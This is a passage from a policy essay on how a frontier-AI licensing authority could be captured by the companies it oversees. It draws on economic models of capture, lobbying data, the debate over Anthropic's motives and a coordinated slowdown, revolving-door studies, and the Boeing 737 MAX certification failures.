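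Let Δ be the value of that silence to the firm. The firm cannot pass all of it to an official. A bribe carries the risk of prosecution, and most officials would value a favour or an expensive dinner at less than it costs. Laffont and Tirole therefore assume that the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give an official one dollar's worth of benefit. The most it can offer is Δ/(1 + λ). The legislature can outbid the firm with a reward for disclosure, s, if

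s ≥ Δ/(1 + λ)

The same condition applies to a lab seeking a licence, except that the lab would want to hide a defect rather than low costs. Suppose a government tester finds that a new model will help a novice make a pathogen. Repairs would take four months and cost the lab $100 million a month in lost profit, so the tester's silence is worth $400 million to the lab. If the lab must spend $4 to give the tester $1 of benefit, the tester could receive up to $100 million, and the government would have to offer at least that much to be sure of an honest report. These numbers are also invented, but frontier models earn enough that the real ones could be very large, and no legislature would pay a civil servant $100 million to report honestly.

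Two remedies are cheaper. Stricter rules on gifts and later employment make influence more expensive. If the lab had to spend $40 for each dollar of benefit, the necessary reward would fall to $10 million. The government could also reduce what the lab has to lose by allowing sales to vetted customers during the repairs. If the delay then cost $10 million a month, silence would be worth only $40 million. With both changes, a reward of $1 million would be enough.

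Laffont and Tirole's first result is that organisations respond to the threat of capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake. In their model, the legislature lets the firm keep less of any saving it makes, which gives the firm less reason to cut its costs. Similarly, an AI lab that loses little when its model fails a test has less reason to make the model safe.

Laffont and Tirole also found that, in their model, pressure from rival interest groups can compound rather than cancel out. For example, a developer might want evidence of danger hidden while its competitor wants evidence of safety hidden. If both succeed, the legislature learns nothing. A group also has more power when it gains from keeping the legislature uninformed, so an industry may have more influence than the size of its stake suggests.

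Two assumptions in Laffont and Tirole's model fit AI badly. The first is that the agency cannot fabricate evidence. Testing an AI system involves so much judgement that a large reward for finding defects would tempt testers to exaggerate them. The second is that the legislature wants only to serve the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. They note that companies seldom need outright bribes. A company can refrain from criticising an agency in public, which an official who wants a quiet life will appreciate, or donate to the campaigns of politicians with influence over the agency.

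### Political money and a divided industry

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the investigative arm of the Project On Government Oversight, added up the US federal lobbying disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer. The three companies spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

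Larger technology companies spend more on lobbying. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent millions on it that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

In January 2026 OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., which made him one of Trump's biggest donors, according to Fortune (2026). MAGA Inc. is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections. Brockman's gift was larger than the three companies' combined lobbying spending for the first nine months of 2026. Another super PAC, the pro-AI Leading the Future, backed five House Democrats in one week in April and planned to support candidates in both parties, according to a Politico report cited by Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*.

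Lobbying can also give officials information they need. Chalfant collected opposing views on whether legislators should listen to AI companies. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, accepted that government should collect information from companies, but thought they should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Nathan Leamer, whose group is affiliated with Leading the Future, argued that rules written without the industry would be ignorant and soon obsolete. Leamer's employer has an interest in that conclusion, but Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also thought that government needed the industry's knowledge to regulate well.

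Large companies disagree about how to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. This contradicts another assumption of the entry-barrier argument, that large companies want the same rules. On 24 July, as the Trump administration debated how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They accepted that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but argued that open models strengthen competition and let more people find and fix weaknesses. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

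Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explained the split largely by how each company makes money. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while a company that sells access to a closed model loses customers to free alternatives. This does not explain why OpenAI and Google signed, but signing a general letter commits a company to little. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that OpenAI, too, had warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

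OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed different state bills. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. If strict rules reliably protected both companies from newcomers, OpenAI would have had good reason to support the stricter bill.

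Licensing could still badly hurt open-weight developers. If the authority revokes a licence, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but the publisher of an open model cannot comply with a recall order. A size exemption would not help Meta, which releases open models, or any other company above the threshold. A recall rule could therefore stop companies from competing through open releases even if compliance cost nothing, and officials might adopt it for sound safety reasons.

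### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported. He was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had described AI as powerful and unpredictable. The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts.

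Sacks objects to any agency that would have to approve models. He calls such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicts long queues for testing and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. He also thinks that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for cheaper copies of its own medicines.

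Amodei replied in a post on X on 15 August that regulation does not always lead to capture and concentrated power, and that its effect depends on what it contains. He wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's 2025 AI transparency law, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic also wants more rigorous tests for models at the frontier than for those behind it, and would slow the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up. He said this slowing would hurt the leading developers' business and help challengers, including open-weight ones.

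The text of Anthropic's proposal supports Amodei on fixed costs. It would exempt nearly all start-ups, which a company trying to burden start-ups with paperwork would not do. Anthropic also suggests safeguards that legislators could choose from, including equal standards for equally capable models and a right for developers to challenge the agency's decisions in court. But the agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year, with input from industry and others. The largest companies could use each review to argue for a lower threshold, so the exemption might not stay as broad.

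Amodei's reply is less complete on open models. He wants rules that allow them while addressing their specific risks, but how far the rules would allow them depends on details such as the recall requirement.

Amodei also argues that AI would concentrate power even without regulation. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma 2026) reports that he attributes this to scaling laws, the tendency of models to improve as developers spend more resources on them. If he is right, licensing might add little to concentration that would happen anyway. Some economists think that AI resembles the railways, because a model is expensive to train and cheap to use, and social media, because more users provide more data for improving it. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that these features do not make AI a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can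 serve the whole market most cheaply. This view makes entry barriers more worrying, because licensing could then destroy competition that would otherwise have lasted.

Libertarians at the Cato Institute share Sacks's fear of capture. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) predicts that an agency with power over releases would probably produce capture, political interference and legal uncertainty. Yet he thinks the White House's informal process may be worse, because a formal regime would at least have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. He wants Congress to pass a statute that sets clear limits on the regulator, since letting officials improvise does not remove the risk of capture.

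The critics have interests too. 404 Media accepted that AI companies may benefit from talk of danger, but found the charge less compelling from Sacks and Elon Musk, who in its view had found a better way to help their own companies and investments by working directly for the president. Since both sides have interests, their motives are a poor guide to a rule's effects. A bill's text is a better guide, because anyone can check its thresholds, its treatment of open models and its appeals process.

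### Is an agreed slowdown a cartel?

The dispute sharpened in September, when Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that the major AI companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks and access badges in their offices to verify the slowdown. He also wanted Congress to require transparency and third-party audits. In a separate letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

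Sacks replied that the companies should stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel". He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

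Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Any lab may slow its own research, but if several agree to slow down together, customers may get worse products or pay more, as they would if the companies had agreed to limit output. In his essay, Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

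On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. They rely almost entirely on press reports and executives' public statements, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky.

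Making an agreement openly is no defence if the agreement itself is unlawful, although companies that fix prices normally hide it. The plaintiffs point out that Congress has passed no exemption and no agency has ordered the companies to slow down.

Commentators disagree about whether antitrust law should change. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warned that fear of antitrust action could deter labs from joint safety testing and information sharing, even when these would clearly benefit the public. In June 2026, three months before Amodei's essay, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examined an earlier Anthropic call for a coordinated slowdown and concluded that antitrust law might prevent one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption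 "a ruse" and proposed its own structure for safety talks.

Labs that share a method for detecting dangerous abilities can still compete on price and quality, but if they also agree when to release their next models, they stop competing on what customers care about most. A narrow exemption could allow joint testing but not agreed release dates, although it would not permit the slowdown that Amodei considers necessary.

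A licensing authority could impose that slowdown itself. Companies that obeyed a binding order would have a much stronger antitrust defence than companies that had made a private agreement. The authority could also prevent the cheating that breaks up many cartels, where each member gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep to it. The Civil Aeronautics Board did this for the airlines by setting fares and keeping newcomers out. A company that wanted a cartel might therefore prefer a licensing authority to a private agreement, but so might a company that sincerely feared an unsafe race.

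How the authority treated companies behind the frontier would help distinguish the two. A cartel has to restrain newcomers as well as its members, or the newcomers will take its customers. Amodei says he would leave challengers free to catch up, so the arrangement would work poorly as a cartel. If the leading developers later asked the authority to slow the challengers too, they would need to show that the weaker models were themselves dangerous.

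## The revolving door between regulator and company

A developer can reward a helpful official with a job after the official leaves government. The two don't have to discuss this in advance, because officials can learn what companies reward by watching whom they hire. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a bribe, by contrast, requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose.

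The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates, in either direction. It could make a licensing authority more lenient, make it stricter, or make its rules more complicated. Researchers have suggested four mechanisms, and each would leave different traces in an agency's records.

| Mechanism | Why it would work | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
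| Leniency for a job | Companies may prefer to hire officials who went easy on them | Officials favour the companies that later hire them, especially when those companies are recruiting |
| Toughness as proof of skill | Companies want people who know the rules and can win cases | Officials who leave for industry have stricter records than those who stay |
| Complex rules | Rules that only insiders understand make insiders more valuable | Rules grow more complicated, and companies hire more officials when rules or fines increase |
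| Sympathy from an old job | Former employees may still see problems as the company does | Officials who came from industry are more lenient than their colleagues |

Zheng's *The revolving door* uses the term "market expansion" for the mechanism in which officials make rules more complex and so increase demand for their own advice. One person can respond to several of these incentives. A tester might be strict with most applicants to build a reputation, but lenient with the one lab she hopes to join.

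### What the studies found

The best evidence that officials trade leniency for jobs comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent decisions from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who made them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. These firms file applications for inventors. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower estimates compare the same examiner's decisions across firms, so a few examiners who approved almost everything cannot explain them.

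Several of Tabakovic and Wollmann's other results count against the possibility that examiners simply admired a firm's work, approved its applications on their merits and then went to work there. Examiners who later left were also 6.2% to 11% more generous to other potential employers in the same ZIP code as the firm that hired them. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners had approved weaker applications. Examiners could not have produced these results by choosing easy cases, because the patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist group.

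In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and about 31% of them left for private law firms. In cases that ended in damages, those who left had won more than their colleagues. The difference was clearest among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm in the top quarter for such work, rather than one with a middling amount, was associated with 28% higher damages in their earlier SEC cases, and with a greater likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive.

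This fits the idea that lawyers show toughness to prove their skill, although better lawyers may simply win more and get better offers. The result held when the researchers tried to control for ability using factors such as education and experience. They also found some signs of favours. Lawyers based in Washington, and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, got weaker results on some measures.

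The study covers only cases that the SEC had already filed, so it would miss an official who talked colleagues out of filing one. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before investigations reached litigation. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described the research on departing SEC staff as inconclusive.

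Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They reasoned that if officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer would leave for industry when enforcement was strict. Instead, more left, and more people also joined the regulators. The researchers thought this fitted the complex-rules mechanism, since people would join to learn new rules and leave to sell that knowledge. But strict enforcement also makes banks need advice, even if no official has made the rules more complex. Lucca and his colleagues call their test somewhat naïve and accept that it cannot rule out favours in individual cases.

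The data on how long bank regulators stay in their jobs may matter more for AI. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The most educated left soonest. An AI licensing authority with the same problem would keep losing the people best able to question a developer's evidence.

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster studied financial firms that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. A firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced the hire. Investors might have expected either favours or better management. In the following quarter, firm-specific volatility in the share price fell by about 7.5% of its average, which suggests the firm was taking less risk. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement in the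 two years before or after a hire. They could see only public enforcement actions, however, and concluded that any favours were "not flagrant".

Broader surveys also suggest that companies hire regulators for their knowledge. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2021) examined the careers of 1.9 million people in senior corporate jobs and found that companies tend to hire officials directly from an agency after it has increased its rules or fines. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that officials who move between government and business enforce rules more strictly than those who don't, and oversee more complex rules. Strict enforcement is reassuring, but the complexity may burden the public if officials helped create it.

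Evidence that regulators sympathize with an industry because they once worked in it is thinner. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) distinguished three attitudes among Australian nursing-home inspectors: identification with the industry, sympathy for homes that struggled to meet standards, and a lack of toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough, but the other two attitudes were associated with hopes of a future industry job, not with a past one. The study's findings on attitudes do not show that any home received a better inspection report than it deserved. In a smaller set of SEC cases, deHaan and his colleagues found no consistent difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not.

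### Which agency a licensing authority would resemble

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers made different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether an examiner favoured a particular firm, while deHaan and his colleagues mostly asked whether lawyers who left were tougher overall. A lawyer who won large damages in nine cases and went easy on a future employer's client in the tenth would still look tough on average. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also notes that researchers reach different conclusions about different agencies.

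Working conditions probably matter too. A patent examiner decides one company's application at a time, with wide discretion. A supervisor has to approve the decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a rubber stamp. Few outsiders will notice if a weak patent gets through. In an SEC case, by contrast, the opposing firm sees how skilled the SEC's lawyer is and may want to hire them.

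Licensing a frontier model would look more like examining a patent, because officials would judge one named company's product against a loose standard, often using confidential evidence. They could also guess who might hire them more easily than patent examiners, who have many possible employers. An AI tester would know that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all likely to be recruiting, and that each would submit another application.

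The patent study may still overstate the danger. An examiner can approve a doubtful patent without anyone senior reading it closely, but the release of a frontier model would draw attention from ministers, journalists and rival companies. Several officials would probably share the decision. A patent examiner also risks little by being too generous, whereas an official who approved a dangerous model could become known for it.

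The effect might also vary by job within the authority. A tester who finds a dangerous ability that the developer missed shows a skill that every developer needs for its own safety work, so toughness could help a tester's career. An official who negotiates release conditions, or decides whether a safeguard is good enough, has less to show an employer beyond contacts and a reputation for being reasonable. If any staff were lenient in the hope of a job, it would more likely be these officials than the testers.

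Officials who write the rules would instead be tempted to make them complicated, because they could later charge companies to explain them. For example, an official could write forty pages of exceptions to the rule for when a modified model counts as a new one, then leave to advise companies on them. Large developers could pay more for that advice. In a study of the 20 biggest diversified American banks, Brezis and Cariolle found that the regulators with the most valuable inside knowledge and connections were more likely to go to the top five. If the same happened in AI, small companies would bear the cost of complying with complicated rules and also have to compete with larger rivals that had hired the best advisers.

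### Moves between AI companies and government

AI companies and government testing offices already recruit from each other. In 2024, Paul Christiano, who had once led a safety team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic the following year. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI.

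The most contentious appointment lasted four days. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, to run the centre, then called CAISI. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cited a Washington Post report that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported a less specific account from the department, in which an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided on a different direction. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

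Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, came from MITRE, a research nonprofit, and had earlier run the Energy Department's science office. He resigned after three months. If the Post's account is right, the White House avoided one conflict of interest but rejected a director with inside knowledge of two of the three leading developers. It may also have objected less to industry ties in general than to a tie with a company it disliked.

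More is known about officials who left government. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), published on 3 August by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, listed 98 former senior staff of the Biden administration who had gone to the AI industry. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total above 100. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9.

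The group defines the AI industry broadly, including chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies and some venture capital firms, so the total is of little use for judging frontier developers in particular. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are more useful, but the people it describes there mostly came from national security or industrial policy. Katrina Mulligan, formerly of the Defense Department, now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Two others at OpenAI came from the Commerce office that subsidised chip factories. Those listed at Anthropic include Tarun Chhabra, formerly of the National Security Council, and Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security. These people know how government works and whom to call, but their government jobs had not involved deciding whether to approve models.

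The count also lacks a comparison with officials who went elsewhere. Pirate Wires looked at 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the top staff had gone to universities and think tanks. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that government service mostly reinforced the careers they already had.

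Companies have recruited Republicans too. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). By October it had appointed at least one more former Trump official, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026) by 财联社, a Chinese financial news service. OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired people from American intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). That reason is sensible, but the National Security Agency's director now decides which models count as "covered", so intelligence officials have become regulators of a kind, and the labs might later hire them.

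People have also moved from business into government. The Revolving Door Project objects that Trump has made technology executives "special government employees", a status for temporary advisers, and filled his science council with investors. These executives and investors may not need jobs at the companies they advise on, but they may own stakes in them.

Critics draw opposite conclusions when officials move to AI companies. The Revolving Door Project expects former officials to help companies win lax rules and government contracts. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group, reported that David Sacks, then at the White House, complained in March 2026 that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic. He was endorsing a claim that the Biden administration had tried to bring AI under central control, so he feared strict rules.

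Defenders of the revolving door reply that hardly anyone else has the necessary skills. This is a good argument for hiring testers, because few people have tried to make a frontier model do something dangerous before its release, and many of them learned how at a lab. It is weaker for the jobs that many former Biden officials took, because a company's government relations office does not need someone who can test a model. Another excuse is that the Trump administration's cuts pushed experienced officials out of government. The Revolving Door Project accepts that this happened to some, but answers that they could have found work outside AI.

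These moves show that the labs and the government draw on the same people, and that officials can reasonably expect a lab to consider hiring them. Some officials may also have done companies favours, but to find out, a researcher would need to link each official's decisions to where that official later worked, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patents.

Even complete records might not show whether officials favor future employers, because a licensing authority would make so few decisions. Suppose officials approved 63% of applications in general, the patent office's average, and 71.5% of those from a company that later hired them. A researcher would need about 470 decisions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At thirty applications a year, that would take more than thirty years, even if half the decisions involved a future employer.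 Detailed records of each test would help more than a list of approvals.

### Pay and company shares

The pay gap between regulator and company is larger in AI than in most of the agencies researchers have studied. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, a patent examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. They consider this gap one of the main reasons examiners leave. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out at just under $200,000, and a capable AI researcher can easily earn more than that at a leading lab, even without shares. Higher salaries would help the authority compete, but ABC News reported that CAISSI's whole budget is $10 million a year, which would pay fifty people $200,000 each with nothing left for computers.

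Shares create a separate problem. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, only after a period of service. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a researcher named Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic after four months with a public warning about the dangers of AI. He said that employees had to stay six months before any shares vested, so he had left with none. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

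Most people who moved from a lab to a licensing authority would have stayed at the lab longer than Coxon did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has $3 million in vested shares and another $2 million that will vest over the next two years. Leaving for government would cost her the $2 million, which is a good reason not to go. If she went and kept her vested shares, a decision that raised her old company's value by 10% would make her $300,000, more than a year's government pay.

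American conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own holdings. An official who came from a leading developer and still owned its shares would have to sell them, which can be difficult before the company is listed on a stock exchange, or stay out of its applications. With only three leading developers, staying out could remove the official from about a third of the most important cases, including those he or she understood best.

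A company could weaken even this protection by letting an employee's shares continue to vest during government service, or by promising to restore them when she returned. An applicant would then be paying part of the official's income. A cooling-off period, which makes officials wait before they join a company they have regulated, would not help if the company made the promise before she entered government.

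## Delegated certification: the FAA and Boeing

A licensing authority that could not hire enough experts might let a developer's own employees do much of the checking that its product complies with the rules. American aviation has used this practice, called delegated certification, for more than fifty years. The FAA, on which Amodei bases his proposal, relied heavily on delegation when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017.

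Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty engineering and secrecy at Boeing, and weak FAA oversight that it called "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". The report is very detailed, but it gives only one party's verdict, because the committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

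### From individual designees to company units

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, called designees, to examine and test designs on its behalf. Some were independent consultants and others worked for the manufacturer whose aircraft they checked, so companies already paid many of the people who certified their products. But the FAA chose the designees, and each dealt directly with a contact at the agency.

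In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which was fully in place by 2009. The FAA now authorises companies instead of individuals, and experienced companies appoint and manage their own designees. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. These engineers went through Boeing managers to reach the FAA's experts, partly to reduce the number of questions the experts had to answer. They could contact the agency directly only to clarify a technical method of showing compliance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found that this arrangement kept designees from raising concerns freely.

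A former Boeing engineer who had served under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The threat may have been weaker than they believed, because the FAA rarely removed designees and in one case took more than three years to remove an engineer whose work had worried it.

Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work because aircraft contain so many specialised systems that an agency would struggle to employ experts on all of them, while a manufacturer's engineers know its designs in detail. The FAA meant to leave familiar, low-risk designs to companies so that its own staff could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

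Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines had one passenger death while operating more than ten million flights a year. This record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation. It is weaker evidence for company-run units, because most airliners in service then were designed before the new programme began.

The FAA's Boeing office had only 24 engineers to supervise all this, six of them senior, and more than 60 designees for each engineer. In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT) found that the FAA had no thorough method for estimating how many staff it needed, and that its inspections often found paperwork errors instead of serious hazards. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, unions representing FAA staff objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They argued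 that expecting a company with a large financial stake to always judge its own designs correctly contradicted human nature.

### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing built the MAX to compete with the new Airbus A320neo by updating an aircraft first certified in 1967. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and placed differently, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could tilt a surface on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It activated when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one.

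Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and a major new function could have prevented that. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, emphasising a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed to this approach. Boeing later answered that employees at the meeting had decided to keep using the name MCAS, but the record shows that this applied only inside the company.

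By then Boeing had evidence that MCAS could be dangerous. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that any of the four designees who knew of this test told the FAA, though no rule required them to. In December 2015 a designee asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

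On 30 March 2016, the managers of the MAX programme approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at low speeds and move the tail surface by up to about 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

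That June, a Boeing test pilot had trouble keeping the aircraft balanced because MCAS kept activating, and a designee questioned whether other pilots could counteract it. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded there was "no real requirement violation", and nobody passed the concern to the FAA.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of its review to Boeing. It delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to figures the committee took from a DOT Office of Inspector General timeline (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated these too. The FAA had never examined the software in detail. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), Boeing had indicated early on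 that MCAS would not activate often.

Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the greater power of its MCAS software, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Some people at the FAA knew about the change because it affected flight tests they took part in, but Courthouse News reported that the agency's certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training had not heard about it. The FAA first analysed MCAS in detail in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. Several of its engineers said they had not seen a full picture of how the software worked before then, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

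### The decision to keep the MAX flying

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control. The aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew survived because an extra pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface.

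The FAA responded in November with an emergency directive that reminded pilots of this procedure but did not mention MCAS. In December the agency estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

The estimate covered several decades and thousands of aircraft, most of them not yet built, so it implied only a small chance of another crash within a few months. Officials also expected the directive to reduce the risk. But any such estimate depends on how quickly pilots respond, and Boeing had not shared the simulator test in which its own pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

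After the Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019, one FAA engineer initially estimated that the risk of another fatal crash was 13 times the agency's standard. Engineers also suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* reported that managers bypassed this warning because it was based on too little flight data and had not gone through managerial review. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reported instead that the FAA had waited for more detailed data and had not overridden any internal recommendation. The agency grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had.

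The inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process, according to HSToday, which makes the delay weaker evidence of favouritism toward Boeing. But a process that keeps an aircraft in service until detailed data confirm the danger helps the manufacturer, even when impartial officials follow it.

### When managers overruled their engineers

FAA managers overruled their specialists on some parts of Boeing's aircraft, but they received no objections to MCAS because most FAA engineers knew too little about it to raise any.

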